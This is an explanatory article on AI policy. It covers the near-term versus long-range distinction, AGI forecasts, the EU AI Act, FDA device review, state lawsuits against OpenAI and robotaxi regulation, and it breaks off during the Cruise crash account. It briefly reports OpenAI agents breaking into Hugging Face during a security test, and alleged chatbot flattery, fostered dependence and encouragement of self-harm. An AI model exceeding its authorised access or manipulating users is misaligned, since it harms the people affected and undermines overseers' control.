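# Near-Term AI Policy and Long-Range AGI Governance: Product Safety, Driverless Cars, Jobs and Advanced AI

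## What counts as near-term and what counts as long-range

AI policy is the study and practice of how societies make decisions about artificial intelligence. Governments make many of those decisions through laws, budgets and regulators, but so do companies, courts and universities. People who work on AI policy have long divided it into near-term and long-range questions. Near-term AI policy covers problems from AI systems in use now or soon to be, such as a driverless car that hits a cyclist, a product that harms its buyer, or a clerk who loses a job to software. Long-range AI governance covers the rules, institutions and agreements that much more capable AI would require. Most long-range writers have in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Many of them call the two categories "short-term" and "long-term".

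### The 2017 definitions

An influential early version of the split comes from a careers guide, *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy* (Brundage, 2017). Miles Brundage wrote it while he was a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Its publisher, 80,000 Hours, advises people on how to do good through their careers.

Brundage defined short-term AI policy as covering the issues that society "is grappling with today". His examples were liability for driverless cars (who pays when a car with no human driver causes a crash), relatively small-scale displacement of workers by machines, algorithmic bias, and increasingly automated surveillance. Long-term AI policy covers issues that arise only when AI is much more advanced, or that become much larger then, particularly if progress is rapid. His examples were AI safety risks and geopolitical instability related to human-level or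 superintelligent AI, and he expected the consequences to last a very long time. He estimated that less than a tenth of AI policy work dealt with such systems.

Brundage called the distinction between near-term and long-term issues "not very solid" for two reasons. People might be overestimating the time left before advanced AI, in which case the long-term issues would arise sooner than expected. The most severe economic effects might also take longer to appear than the safety problems, which would change the order in which governments had to deal with them. He kept the distinction as a preliminary one because it matched a common view at the time that human-level AI was unlikely very soon but would transform society if it came.

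Another weakness is that both definitions depend on the word "today", so a problem can move from long-term to short-term just because AI has improved.

### What AGI means

The long-range side relies heavily on the concept of AGI, which has no agreed definition. In a 2017 podcast interview from 80,000 Hours, *Miles Brundage on the world’s desperate need for AI strategists*, the host described AGI as a system that could do most or all of the tasks humans could do. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), a survey of AI researchers, used a stricter concept, "high-level machine intelligence", which requires machines to beat people on both quality and cost at every task, without any human help. Machines could easily be able to do most tasks decades before they meet this stricter standard.

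Researchers later tried to define AGI in measurable terms. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires an AI to match the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It uses a standard psychological theory of human intelligence to split general intelligence into ten domains, such as reasoning, memory and perception, and adapts human tests for each. On this scale, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Both models are now old, so the scores show how fast AI was improving more than where it stands today. Results also varied widely by domain, with high scores on knowledge and very low ones on long-term memory.

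How much hangs on the choice of definition is the subject of Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*. The paper takes one strong claim, that current systems already are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and runs it through rival families of definition:

- Definitions based on task performance supported the claim.
- Definitions that rank systems by depth and breadth of ability did not. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" put the language models of the time on its lowest rung, "Emerging AGI".
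- Definitions based on human psychological testing did not support it either.
- Nor did definitions based on how efficiently a system learns new skills.
- Economic definitions gave no verdict, because they need evidence that machines actually replace labour.
- A last group of critics rejects the yes-or-no question.

Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, and some of that evidence is now out of date. The best entry in a 2025 competition solved 24% of the private problems in ARC-AGI, a test of learning on unfamiliar puzzles, and the models of late 2026 score far higher. Newer models can change the individual verdicts, but a government would still have to choose which definition to write into law, and that choice determines when any rule tied to AGI takes effect.

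"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. One attraction of the term is that there is always a frontier, so nobody has to announce that it has arrived. But the term doesn't specify an absolute level of ability, so frontier models from 2023 and 2026 share the label despite very different abilities.

### Four scales under one pair of words

Three years after Brundage's guide, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, went through the ways researchers were using the two labels. Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone, then at Oxford and Cambridge, found that writers were packing four different things into them:

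- Capabilities: does the issue come from current AI, or from much more advanced AI?
- Impacts: do the effects on society fall now, or much further into the future?
- Certainty: do people understand the issue fairly well, or is it speculative?
- Extremity: does the work take in harms of every size, or give priority to very large ones?

Issues can be placed on a spectrum by when they arise or by what the technology can do, and a writer can switch between the two without noticing. Brundage defined short-term issues by timing and long-term issues by capability, so a problem can satisfy both definitions or neither.

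The table below roughly applies Prunkl and Whittlestone's scales to four familiar policy problems. Prunkl and Whittlestone did not score particular problems themselves. "Loss of control" here means AI systems acting against the wishes of the people responsible for them, in ways those people cannot stop.

| Problem | Capabilities | Impacts | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars | Current | Now | High: regulators can count trips and crashes | Low to moderate: harm comes one crash at a time |
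| Modest job loss | Current | Now and over the next few years | Medium: losses are visible, their cause often isn't | Moderate: grave for the worker, limited for the economy |
| Full automation of work | Far more advanced | Probably later, then lasting | Low | Very high |
| Loss of control over AI | More advanced for the worst cases; current for small ones | Small cases now; the worst could be permanent | Low for the worst cases | Highest: could include human extinction |

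Driverless cars are clearly near-term and full automation is clearly long-range, which is probably why the two labels felt natural for so long. The other two rows are harder to classify. In particular, the classification of loss of control depends on whether one means a small incident or a catastrophe.

Confusing the scales has led to misunderstandings. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni argued against the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had made the case for worrying about superhuman AI in his book *Superintelligence*. Etzioni said such AI was no threat to humanity, and cited survey evidence that experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument never assumed superintelligence was close. As Prunkl and Whittlestone read the exchange, the two sides actually disagreed about how important and feasible it was to work on the risk already. Etzioni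 had used evidence about when superhuman AI might arrive to answer a claim about how extreme its effects could be. The division into camps, which the researcher Seth Baum had named "presentists" and "futurists", made such mistakes easier.

### Cases that fall on both sides

Some effects of current AI may last a very long time. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether injustices from today's algorithms could have irreversible consequences for inequality, and whether data-intensive applications are permanently changing what people expect of privacy. On their scales, such issues are near-term in capabilities and long-term in impacts. They suspected that researchers were neglecting these issues because they didn't clearly belong to either the near-term or the long-term camp, and they placed their own work in this category. Brundage had earlier thought that most policy decisions about narrow, near-term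 systems were unlikely to have extremely long-lasting effects in themselves.

The two views are closer than they look, because they use "long" to mean different spans of time. Suppose a lender's software wrongly shuts a neighbourhood out of mortgages for ten years. The families there could easily be poorer two generations later, and to a legislature two generations is a long time. Someone who worries about human extinction is thinking of centuries, or of irreversible changes. It is easy to believe that effects like the lender's could last for decades, but the claim that they could last for centuries needs a mechanism, and Prunkl and Whittlestone raised that possibility as a question without supplying one.

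They also pointed to a gap in the middle, which covers AI more advanced than the present kind but well short of AGI, and effects five to ten years out. Counting from 2020, that means 2025 to 2030.

Job loss is even harder to classify because it can happen at almost any scale. Brundage listed only "relatively small-scale" displacement as short-term and did not say where large-scale displacement begins. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale and Oxford, solved this by adding a category. His lecture slides from about the same period, *Governing the AI Revolution*, listed effects on employment among the near-term challenges, but put mass labour displacement on a separate list of "extreme challenges from near-term AI", along with mass surveillance and threats to nuclear stability. In this scheme, AI could cause a very large economic upheaval before AGI exists.

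The forecasts in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) show no point where a near-term problem ends and a long-range one starts. The paper surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018 about the share of paid human tasks that machines could feasibly do. The median answer was 21.5% at that time, rising to 40% in five years and 60% in ten. Respondents gave even odds that AI systems would be able to automate 90% of tasks within 25 years and 99% within 50. These are guesses about what is technically possible, and they don't translate directly into lost jobs.

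If there is such a point, it probably lies in the policies rather than the technology. Unemployment insurance and retraining both depend on most people still working and on displaced workers having other jobs to move to. Somewhere on the way to 99%, those conditions stop holding, and a government needs a different way to distribute income. Nobody knows at what percentage that happens. If Brundage was right that severe economic effects could trail the safety problems, then full automation, which looks like a larger version of a near-term issue, could be the last of these issues to arrive.

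### What people expected in 2016, and what happened

Driverless cars were the standard near-term example, and the companies building them made confident promises. In August 2016, *Ford says it will have a fully autonomous car by 2021* (Durbin, 2016) reported that Ford intended to have a car with no steering wheel or pedals on the road within five years, at first for ride-hailing. John Zimmer, co-founder and president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, wrote in *Lyft Co-Founder* that he expected self-driving fleets to provide most Lyft rides within five years. *Lyft’s President Says Car Ownership Will ‘All But End’ in U.S. Cities* (Kokalitcheva, 2016) reported that he expected both private car ownership in major US cities to have all but ended and Lyft's human drivers to be gone by 2025. Kokalitcheva noted that the forecast required both technology and regulation to move very quickly.

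All of these dates passed without the promised result, but driverless taxis do operate in a limited number of places. *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reported that Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, was operating in 15 US cities in October 2026, with 15 more to follow. Waymo gave 15 million rides in 2025, more than triple the year before. In November, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reported state data showing 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week.

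The driverless car business is not yet settled. Waymo's cars drive nearly half their miles without a passenger, according to Hubbard. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo and several smaller ventures lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $372 million. A decade after Ford's announcement, driverless cars are still a near-term problem in the sense that most cities have yet to deal with them.

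Expectations for AGI were much more cautious. Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 responded, about a fifth of those contacted. Their combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence within 45 years (by 2061) and a 10% chance by 2025.

Those dates were never very firm. When Grace and colleagues asked some of the researchers a logically similar question, about when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, the 50% date moved 77 years later, to 2138. Such a large gap between forecasts for nearly the same event shows how much survey answers depend on wording, and it is a reason to be wary of any policy that relies on a single date. Forecasts also varied with where respondents had studied. Those with undergraduate degrees from Asia gave an aggregate forecast of 30 years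 for high-level machine intelligence, compared with 74 years for those with degrees from North America.

Later rounds of the survey show which way opinion went. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) compares three of them:

| 50% chance of | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Machines able to do every occupation | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

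The forecast date for machines being better than people at every task hardly changed for six years, then moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The forecast for every occupation moved 48 years earlier between the same two surveys. The date by which machines have a 10% chance of being better at every task moved from 2025 to 2029, then back to 2027.

It is too early in 2026 to show that a forecast of 2061 was wrong, but some of the narrower predictions can already be tested. The researchers in the 2016 survey expected AI to match the best human entrants in the Putnam competition, a very hard mathematics contest for undergraduates, in about 2050, and to routinely prove theorems worthy of top journals in about 2059. By late 2026 AI systems had gone well past contest problems and were proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. The 2059 date was clearly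 a poor guess, although one can argue about whether AI has fully met that milestone, which also requires it to come up with the theorems itself, without help.

AI100's *AI Policy, Now and in the Future (Annotated)* (2021) reproduces the 2016 conclusion of a panel of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence that advances would arrive gradually and build on what already existed, which would make it easier for people to adapt. The panel added that small improvements in technique, computing power or data could occasionally produce something game-changing. Large language models fit that exception rather well, since they owe much of their progress to more computing power and more data.

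So the standard near-term example ran years late, while much of the progress that people had classed as long-range came early. This is partly because the forecasts were about different things. Ford and Lyft were predicting deployment, which needs factories, permits, insurance and paying customers in one city after another. The survey respondents were predicting what machines would be able to do. Prunkl and Whittlestone wanted people to keep this distinction between capabilities and impacts in mind, and it applies to AGI too. If AGI arrived next year, its effects on most workplaces could still take much longer.

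### What is left of the distinction

The timing part of the distinction has held up worst. In 2017, loss of control was a standard example of a long-term issue. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a security test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and a form of the problem then met Brundage's definition of a short-term issue. People who still use "long-range" to mean "decades away" are relying on a forecast that the forecasters have been revising.

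Investigators can now study real episodes of AI agents exceeding their instructions, as crash investigators study collisions. But nobody has observed an AI catastrophe on the scale that worries long-range researchers, or an economy in which machines do all the work. People still have to reason about both from arguments, experiments and small precedents, which reasonable people weigh very differently.

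Near-term and long-range risks still differ as much as ever in how extreme they are. The median researcher in the 2016 survey gave a 5% chance that high-level machine intelligence would turn out extremely badly, with human extinction as the example. No plausible failure of a driverless taxi service would be nearly as bad. A city with thousands of driverless trips a day can learn from a crash, order a repair and let the cars back on the road, but rules meant to prevent an irreversible disaster have to work the first time. That holds whether the systems are two years away or forty, so "long-range" remains a usable label as long as it refers to the power of the systems and the reach of the consequences.

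If AGI arrives early, there is less time to prepare for it. Brundage wanted people to start on the long-term questions in 2017, partly because solutions could take years to put in place and some questions are easier to settle before powerful interests have formed around the answers. He also thought nobody could rule out a sudden advance. A new international agency that takes fifteen years to negotiate and staff was a reasonable project for someone who expected AGI around 2061, but it would open too late if AGI arrives in the early 2030s, which makes existing institutions much more important on that timeline.

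## Safety rules for AI products already in use

Governments regulate most AI products with four basic instruments, all much older than AI. Regulators often apply several of them to the same product.

| Instrument | Who must act | When | On what evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before sale | The maker applies and an authority decides | Before the first sale | The maker's tests and trials, which the authority reviews |
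| Self-certification | The maker; a regulator checks some products later | Before the first sale | The maker's own tests against a published standard |
| Incident reporting | The maker, and sometimes the user | Within a set time after an accident or failure | The facts of the case, such as the injury and the product version |
| Liability | An injured person or a government sues and a court decides | Usually after harm | Whatever documents and testimony the two sides can obtain |

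Approval can stop a bad product before anyone gets hurt, but it is slow and expensive. Officials mostly see the tests the maker ran, so they can miss a fault if a trial covered too narrow a group of patients. They also have a reason to be overcautious, because the public will blame them for approving a device that kills someone but rarely hears about people who died waiting for one that would have helped.

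Self-certification is quicker, but it leaves the judgement to the company that wants to sell the product. It works best when the standard is precise enough that an inspector can buy the product later and repeat the test. An inspector can measure a braking distance, but somebody must first specify how to measure whether software is "fair".

Incident reporting depends on people noticing a failure, tracing it to the product and being willing to report it. Even honest reports give only the number of failures, and a regulator can learn little from that number without knowing how often people used the product. Reports also come only after the first victims have been hurt.

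Someone who sues over an injury generally has to show that the maker was careless or sold a defective product, and that this caused the harm. Cases take years, and a bankrupt company can't pay. Liability can still prevent accidents, because a company that expects to pay for them has a reason to avoid them.

### What the EU requires of a high-risk system

The European Union's AI Act, a general law on AI that entered into force in August 2024, combines these instruments. Its strictest product rules cover "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a product that already needs an independent check under EU law, such as a lift, or a safety component of one. It can also be high-risk because its use is listed in the Act's Annex III. The National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples.

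Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. Under the Act, it has to do the following:

1. Work out whether the software is high-risk. Ranking applicants is on the list. A vendor whose tool does only a narrow clerical task may be exempt, but must document its reasoning before sale and register the tool.
2. Run a risk management process for the whole life of the product, which means identifying foreseeable harms, reducing them and testing the result.
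3. Check that the training and test data suit the purpose, and look for bias.
4. Write technical documentation, build in automatic logs, and give employers instructions that explain how accurate the software is and where it fails.
5. Design the software so that a person can oversee it and override its results, and make it suitably accurate, robust and secure against attack.
6. Set up a quality management system, assess whether the product meets the requirements, sign a declaration that it does, attach the CE mark (the EU's safety label) and register the system in an EU database.
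7. Monitor the software after sale and report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning about them, or 10 days if someone has died.

The employer has duties too. It must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the software, keep the logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using the system.

For a hiring tool, step six is self-certification. AI inside a medical device more often needs an outside review by a "notified body", an organisation that a government has designated to check products. In both cases the requirements are quite general. For example, the Act doesn't specify how accurate a hiring tool must be or how to measure accuracy. European standards organisations were supposed to supply that detail, and a company that followed their standards could presume that it complied with the law.

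The EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The main reasons it gave were that the standards were late and so were many of the national authorities that were supposed to enforce the Act. The rules for uses on the Annex III list, including hiring, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The rules for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. According to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the old deadlines.

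In December 2026, the hiring vendor does not yet have to follow any of the seven steps. It may have even more time, because a system already on the market before the deadline is exempt until its design changes significantly, and the vendor can keep selling new copies of it. This gives companies a reason to launch in November 2027, just before the deadline, and then leave the design alone, although few software companies can do that for long. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

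The European Union also moved AI in machinery from the main scheme to the separate law on machines, which is to have comparable requirements by August 2028. The amendment's preamble states the aim of avoiding further delays, but the European Commission's guidance on monitoring products after sale isn't due until 2 September 2027, three months before companies with listed uses will need it.

### A medical device in the United States

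The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has regulated medical devices since long before they contained AI. Devices can reach the market by three main routes. Most take the easiest one, in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. The riskiest devices need full approval, usually with clinical trials. The third route, De Novo, is for devices with low or moderate risk and no comparable earlier device.

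The FDA authorized IDx-DR, a program that looks for eye damage from diabetes, through the De Novo route in 2018. It was the first device the FDA allowed to give a screening result without a clinician also interpreting the image. A nurse or assistant photographs the patient's retinas with a particular model of camera. The software then recommends either a referral to an eye specialist or another test in 12 months.

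The company tested the program on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites, and specialists at an independent centre graded the patients' eyes for comparison. Of the 819 patients with complete results, 198 had more than mild disease. The software caught 173 of them, missed 25, and wrongly flagged 65 of the other 621 patients. The FDA judged this good enough for screening in primary care, where many diabetics would otherwise miss their eye exams. It limited the device to adults without certain existing eye problems.

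All of that evidence was about one version of the software. Ordinarily, a maker needs a new FDA review for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. That rule is reasonable for a hip implant but awkward for software that its maker could improve every month by training it on more images. Many companies responded by freezing their algorithms.

In 2022 Congress created another option, the predetermined change control plan. The maker submits the plan with the device. It describes the changes the maker expects to make, how it will test each one, what result counts as a pass, and what could go wrong. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can release those updates without another FDA review. An eye-screening company could, for example, get advance permission to support a second camera, provided that the software performs as well on test images from that camera. Using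 the same software to look for glaucoma would be a new purpose and need a new review. The AI Act has a similar provision for systems that keep learning after sale.

The FDA also requires incident reports. Makers normally have 30 days to report a death or serious injury that their device may have caused, and five working days if they must act urgently to prevent further serious harm.

Approval can weaken liability, however. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that full FDA approval blocks most state-law claims that a device was unsafe, an example of national law overriding state law, or preemption. Devices that came to market by comparison with an older product usually don't have this protection, which makes some sense because the FDA has examined them less closely. But the ruling also means that the safety of the riskiest devices depends heavily on the FDA's review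 being correct.

### Eight states against OpenAI

No US regulator had to approve ChatGPT before OpenAI released it to the public, so the courts have done much of the policing. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that the states shared lawyers and that their complaints had long passages in common.

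The states mainly claim that OpenAI assured the public, and parents especially, that its products were safe when they were not. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged suicide and violence, gave dangerous medical advice and reinforced delusions. They also say OpenAI used flattery and imitated emotion to make users dependent, and collected children's data without proper consent. The complaints also cover the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and Iowa has a separate count about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents.

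All this comes under consumer protection law, which gives the states a big advantage. A state suing for deception can generally win by proving that the company's safety claims were misleading, whereas a parent suing over a child's death generally has to prove that the chatbot caused it.

OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). It had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, and Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) noted that all of the alleged incidents may predate it. The states doubt that the teen version is any safer, and the watchdog group Common Sense Media found that some of its protections don't work as intended.

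Other states have also sued OpenAI. Florida was the first, in June. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reported that the state was seeking up to $10,000 per violation on grounds including negligence and strict liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness. In September, Florida asked for a temporary injunction, a court order that would apply before any trial, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer*. Texas sued in October, as Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reported, and California sued in November, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

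The outcome of these cases is hard to predict. Websites have long relied on Section 230, a federal law that protects them from liability for what their users post. But a chatbot's text is written by the company's own product, and Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, reported that courts had refused to extend the protection to chatbots. Companies have a better chance of arguing that they didn't cause the harm or couldn't have foreseen it. A woman who sued OpenAI over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University says ChatGPT encouraged the attack. OpenAI answered that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

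The states could copy their recent success against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Forty-two attorneys general sued the company in 2023 over harm to young users, and in August 2026 it agreed to an $18 billion settlement and stronger protections for children. The case took about three years, and the new protections bind only Meta. OpenAI replaces its models far more often than every three years, so by the time a court rules on one version of ChatGPT, the public will probably be using a very different one.

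### Why the tools suit some products better than others

The four instruments work best when a product has a defined purpose, when people can see it fail, and when they can tell who made it. IDx-DR meets all three conditions. Its purpose can be stated in one sentence, so the FDA could decide what to test and what counted as a good result. An eye specialist can examine the same patient and check whether the software was wrong. One company makes the product, and that company can be inspected or sued.

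ChatGPT has no specific medical purpose like IDx-DR's. In October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI over her death, alleging that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for reducing the medication that controlled her seizures. They accuse the company of practising medicine without a licence, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. A program sold specifically for adjusting seizure medication would very likely have needed the FDA's permission first. US law defines a medical device by its intended use, so a general chatbot can give much the same advice without going through the process that IDx-DR did. A regulator trying to close this gap would have to test ChatGPT as a doctor, a lawyer, a tutor and a friend, and those tests would still miss most of its uses.

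EU law also relies on purpose. The amended AI Act defines a safety function by what the system is for, and its preamble lets the provider decide what that is, although a component also counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger people. Since 2 December 2026, the same amendment has banned companies from selling AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent, even if they designed it for something else, when such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the safeguards are inadequate. The ban shows that a law can regulate a general-purpose product, but it does so by naming a particular harm, which lawmakers must already know about.

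Some ordinary products fail the second condition. A rejected job applicant sees only the rejection and can't tell whether the software ranked her fairly. Bias becomes visible only when somebody compares thousands of decisions, which is why the AI Act's requirements for logs and data matter so much for hiring. Chatbots leave better records of individual cases. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* describes a father in Lebanon whose 15-year-old son died. He counted 32 uses of the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT, and believes the conversations persuaded the boy that someone of his character was bound to suffer. A court can read those sessions, but it still has to decide how much the chatbot's words contributed to the death.

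The maker of ChatGPT is easy to identify, but responsibility is harder to assign when one company publishes a model for anyone to download, a second modifies it and a third builds it into a product, since each can blame the others. Even when the maker is known, liability works only if the harm is small enough for a company to pay for. Idaho's complaint against OpenAI lists "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse" among the harms to the public. A court could fine OpenAI for misleading consumers about that risk, but damages paid after a collapse would not help anyone.

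## How driverless cars are regulated

Driverless cars should be among the easier AI products to regulate because they have one purpose, their failures are easy to notice, and the responsible company is usually easy to identify. Governments also have decades of experience regulating cars, but they have always regulated vehicles and drivers separately. In the United States, the federal government sets rules for vehicles and the states license drivers, so it is unclear who should check software that drives.

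### Who is driving

SAE International, an engineering society, sorts driving automation into six levels, and many laws borrow from its scheme.

| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brakes briefly in an emergency | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest of the driving |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road constantly and steps in when needed |
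| 3 | Does all the driving in stated conditions | May look away, but must take over when the system asks |
| 4 | Does all the driving in stated conditions, and stops safely by itself if something goes wrong | Nothing |
| 5 | Does all the driving anywhere a person could | Nothing |

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety in the US. Its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* defines only levels 3 to 5 as automated driving systems, because a level 2 driver has to stay fully engaged at all times. The levels describe how responsibility is divided between the driver and the software, not how well the software drives. Tesla's "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" is therefore level 2, even if its owner rarely has to intervene.

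Responsibility shifts at level 3 because the person no longer has to watch the road. It would be unfair to blame someone for hitting a pedestrian when the maker had told them they could look away. But the handover from car to person is a weakness of level 3. Someone who has been watching a film gets a few seconds to understand the traffic and take the wheel, and if the car crashes during those seconds, the driver and the maker can each claim that the other was in control. Robotaxi companies avoid this problem by building level 4 cars, which work only in stated conditions, such as certain streets of one city in reasonable weather, but never need a passenger's help.

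### Getting a robotaxi without pedals onto US roads

NHTSA writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover equipment such as brakes, lights, mirrors and airbags. It wrote many of them when every car had a human driver. As Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* explains, the standard for car brakes requires a foot pedal. The standards don't explicitly require a steering wheel, although some refer to one indirectly.

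None of the standards covers the driving itself. A new car must be able to stop within a certain distance, but no federal test checks whether its software detects a child in the road. In a 2026 decision quoted in Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026), NHTSA acknowledged that when considering an exemption, it "has no authority to require a higher level of safety performance" from the driving system.

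US carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal standards, and NHTSA may check them later. In 2022, Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, self-certified a vehicle with four inward-facing seats and no steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA investigated whether the certification was valid. The dispute ended in August 2025, when NHTSA gave Zoox an exemption for demonstrations. According to Just Auto, NHTSA also made Zoox remove or cover any claim that its vehicles met all the federal standards. NHTSA's terms allowed Zoox to carry passengers but not charge them.

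To charge fares, Zoox needed a broader exemption. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) lists the four grounds on which a company can ask for one:

- Complying would cause it serious financial hardship, and it has tried in good faith.
- The exemption would help it develop a new safety feature at least as good as the standard.
- The exemption would help it develop a low-emission vehicle without making the vehicle unreasonably less safe.
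- Complying would prevent it from selling a vehicle that is at least as safe overall as an ordinary one.

Zoox succeeded on the last ground. NHTSA excused it from parts of eight standards, including those on brakes, mirrors and windscreen wipers. The exemption runs from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028 and covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year. Zoox must report crashes and inappropriate stops, and NHTSA can adjust the conditions as the technology changes. According to Aletihad (2026), NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, told reporters, "We have the ability to pull the exemption if we see major safety issues".

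Tesla instead self-certified its Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi that also lacks a steering wheel and pedals, and began commercial service in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026. NHTSA opened an audit the same day. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) estimates that the audit covers 1,000 vehicles, and investigators will consider how far Tesla relied on its own judgment that some standards don't apply to such a car. Tesla had until 30 October to respond. There was still no public result in early December, according to 凤凰网's *美国无方向盘无踏板自动驾驶车辆联邦法规即将落地，特斯拉Cybercab合规路径将明确* (2026), a Chinese news report. By then Tesla had expanded to Dallas and planned to open in Miami on 10 December.

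Zoox and Tesla have fairly similar vehicles but face very different constraints. Zoox has a cap and extra reporting duties, while Tesla has neither as long as its reading of the law holds up. If that reading fails, Tesla might have to recall the cars or ask for an exemption after all. Transport Topics reported that General Motors stopped work on its Origin, another vehicle without manual controls, in 2024, partly because of regulatory uncertainty. Waymo has largely avoided the problem by putting its driving system in cars that still have steering wheels and pedals.

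Federal permission is not enough, because states control who may drive on their roads. In California, a robotaxi company needs permits from the motor vehicle department to operate without a driver, and from the Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers. Zoox (2025) had to explain to the commission why its vehicle had no speedometer or conventional wipers, which inspectors would ordinarily look for under the state's rules for passenger carriers. After the federal exemption, the company was still working with regulators in California and Nevada on paid rides, according to Smart Cities Dive. Virginia had no driverless cars in September 2026, but Pope (2026) reported in *Virginia doesn't have driverless cars yet* that its legislators would consider changing that in 2027.

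### Crash reports and recalls

NHTSA learns about many of the failures of driverless cars on the road through its Standing General Order, which it first issued in 2021 and which applies to 106 named companies. According to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), a company must report a crash on a public road if its automated driving system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact and the crash meets certain conditions. It must report within five days if the crash killed someone, sent anyone to hospital, set off an airbag, led to a vehicle being towed, or involved hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable person.

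Less serious crashes go into a monthly report if they damaged property and meet at least one of three conditions: the expected damage is over $1,000, the robotaxi hit something, or no other vehicle was involved. Companies must report an allegation even before they have checked it.

From June to December 2025, NHTSA received reports of 517 alleged crashes with automated driving systems and 787 with level 2 systems. These reports alone aren't enough to compare the systems' safety, because NHTSA's reporting order doesn't require companies to report miles driven, which are needed to calculate crash rates. Most level 2 cars also belong to private owners, so the maker may never hear about a crash. NHTSA describes the order as an early-warning system for defects. By July 2026, the agency's follow-up of reports under the current version had contributed to seven investigations and seven recalls.

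A recall is NHTSA's main way to change how a car drives. Any maker that finds a defect posing an unreasonable safety risk must tell NHTSA and fix it for free, and the agency can order a recall if the maker refuses. For driving software, the fix is often an update over the internet. Waymo recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended freeway service in 2026 after its cars drove through construction zones at speed, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Zoox recalled its software over how the vehicles handled heavy smoke. Updates can change how a whole fleet drives overnight, which is impossible with human drivers, but a recall can only fix a defect after someone has found it.

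### What Cruise left out

The biggest test of the reporting rules came on 2 October 2023 in San Francisco. A human driver hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her too and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres).

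At the time, the Standing General Order required a report within a day of the most serious crashes and another after ten days. NHTSA (2021) had explained that it wanted prompt notice and that the second deadline gave the company more time to gather information. Cruise filed the first report on time, but neither that report nor the ten-day report mentioned the dragging.
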